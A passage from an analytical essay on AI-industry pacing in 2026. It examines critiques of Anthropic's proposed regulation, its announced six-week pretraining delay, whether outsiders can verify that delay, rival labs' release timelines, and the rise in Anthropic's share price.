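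After the first pacing essay, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) made a version of the objection that doesn't depend on motives. Karpf accepted that a commercial race could have terrible results, but noted that Anthropic was winning it while preparing to go public. He thought Amodei was the wrong person to decide the pace, however sincere he might be. The Freedom Bunker account quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of a video start-up, who argued that incumbents would get to write rules that only large laboratories can afford to follow, which would keep others out.

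Anthropic's proposals partly address Le Pogam's point. Its June framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small start-up would be exempt, but so would a small developer that found a cheap way to build a very capable model, and that developer could continue while the larger companies waited.

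Whether a rule helps the leader depends on its design. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If a law forces both companies to work at half speed, the follower needs six months to get where the leader is today, so the lead lasts twice as long. If the law stops everyone at a fixed level of capability and the leader has already reached it, the follower catches up in three months. The charge that a rule favours the leader is therefore more plausible against a uniform speed limit than against a capability limit. A waiting period that applied only to models advancing the frontier would also favour the follower.

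HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the proposed evaluators belong to a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. This is a partisan opinion piece, but experts who spoke to Reuters had a narrower version of the same concern, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Having a government agency assign the evaluators would address that objection, though Le Pogam would presumably then ask who oversees the agency.

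### Anthropic's delay

In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. He wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

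Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus it filed for its share sale on 26 October said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to better protect the weights against theft. Anthropic listed this among the risks to its business, where it also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The prospectus as quoted there gives only security as the reason, while Amodei's essay adds alignment. Anthropic may have widened the purpose of the delay between October and November, or it may have told investors only the reason that mattered most to them.

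Anthropic took several other steps:

- It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this rule as experimental.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are to follow.
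- It put some general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.
- It began to assess the risks before large training runs as well as before releases.

None of these steps depends on what competitors do, so the delay is a unilateral pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows it to pause whenever it thinks fit, but doesn't appear to have required this delay. Anthropic can end the delay at any time. Tech Trenches had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. It complains that the new commitment no longer depends on rivals but still gives Anthropic a way out, because Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied.

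Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, losing six full weeks would erase nearly half of a company's lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese one.

But Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress. Pretraining is only one stage of training, and the company's researchers could spend the delay on later stages, experiments or better preparation for the run. Some of the computing power could serve customers. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may slow the company for longer than the delay does, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what they would otherwise have built.

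If Anthropic now makes two weeks' worth of last year's progress every week, as METR estimates, a year with six weeks of complete standstill would still contain 92 weeks' worth. Anthropic would be moving about 1.8 times as fast as it did a year earlier, instead of twice as fast. That fits Amodei's description of pacing, in which progress "will still seem fast", but a slowdown of this size would be far from enough on its own for safety research to catch up.

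### The lead Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei claims that Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. In October he wrote on X that it had held back Mythos, then its strongest model, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

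If the claim is right, this is the clearest case so far of a leader losing some of its lead through restraint. But competitors could have narrowed the gap by carrying on as planned, so it doesn't show that they took advantage of that restraint.

The claim is also hard to test. Amodei gave no figure for the original lead or for how much of it Anthropic had lost. A company that holds back a release loses customers and revenue, but it can still use the model in its own research, which a training delay would prevent. Anthropic could have lost much of its lead in products while keeping most of its lead in research.

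### Can outsiders verify the delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic published the original November date before the delay, and outsiders can't see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches concludes that nobody else can check the schedule. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint.

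The three replies differ in strength. The prospectus is the best evidence, because a company that misleads investors in one risks legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus is better evidence that a delay happened than of why it happened, since a company could truthfully report postponing a run that wasn't ready.

Another LessWrong reader, Jacob Young, thought that someone inside Anthropic would blow the whistle if the public statement were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible for an outright lie, but less so for a delay with mixed motives, because an employee might not recognise the statement as misleading. RogerDearnaley, also on LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic was making other sacrifices besides the delay, such as moving researchers to safety work. Those changes are also internal to the company, but more people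 would notice if the claims about them were false.

METR could settle much of the question. Its six evaluators have access to Anthropic's internal systems, and the company can't veto what they publish about its practices. They could report whether Anthropic had a plan for November, when it changed the plan and why. If evaluators can't confirm something this simple, competitors have little reason to trust them to verify a joint slowdown.

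### What rivals said and did

On the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of the "real competitive cost" of OpenAI's own pause. Both leading companies were now presenting restraint as a sacrifice. That may be true, but each has an interest in saying so, because a pause that hurts a company makes it look more sincere to the public and strengthens the case for binding everyone else.

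Anthropic and the other large developers kept releasing models. The table lists the main events. The entries for Google and the Chinese company Moonshot come from Freedom Bunker's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **From mid-October** | Google releases the first of four Gemini 4 models |
| **26 October** | Anthropic discloses the delay in its prospectus |
| **4 November** | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro |
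| **9 November** | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations only |
| **18 November** | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth of its models |
| **19 November** | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| **30 November** | Amodei announces the delay in his second essay |

Google said that Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. One reaction to Amodei's essay contrasted his call for a speed limit with Google, which showed no sign of slowing down. The dates don't support the idea that Google sped up because Anthropic had slowed down. Google's first October releases came before the prospectus, and all four came before the essay. Only a November release could have been a response to the prospectus, and only if Google brought forward a model that was nearly finished. Moonshot, too, could only have brought forward a release, because it published its model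 nine days after Anthropic's filing and must have trained it earlier.

Google may have a stronger reason to continue than Anthropic's delay. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If a company's models are starting to speed up its own research, each month of work is worth more, whether or not a rival has paused.

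No report up to 2 December shows that Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer matched the delay or changed its plans to exploit it. But it is too early to expect much evidence. A company exploiting the pretraining delay would try to finish its own next model before Anthropic finished the postponed one, and it will take months to see which finishes first. Such a company might enlarge a training run in December and not release the resulting model until well into 2027.

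A rival would also have to consider how much it could gain. Anthropic's existing models stay on sale throughout, and Freedom Bunker relays reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. If that's true, a rival could surpass every model Anthropic sells and still not be in the lead.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 (15.9 per cent) on 30 November to close at $106.45. They might have fallen if investors had thought the delay would seriously weaken the company against its competitors. A company whose value rises when it announces restraint would also have less to fear from pausing alone.

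The price movement is poor evidence for this. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. It also reports that the shares were up only about 7 per cent in the morning. We would expect the further rise before the close if index funds did much of the buying, although it doesn't prove that they did.

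Investors had also known since October, before the shares were first sold to the public, about a delay of more than a month. The essay's figure of at least six weeks added little to that, and its main news was the proposed law. Investors could have bought the shares because they expected Congress to slow Anthropic's competitors, or simply because they thought better security makes a company worth more.
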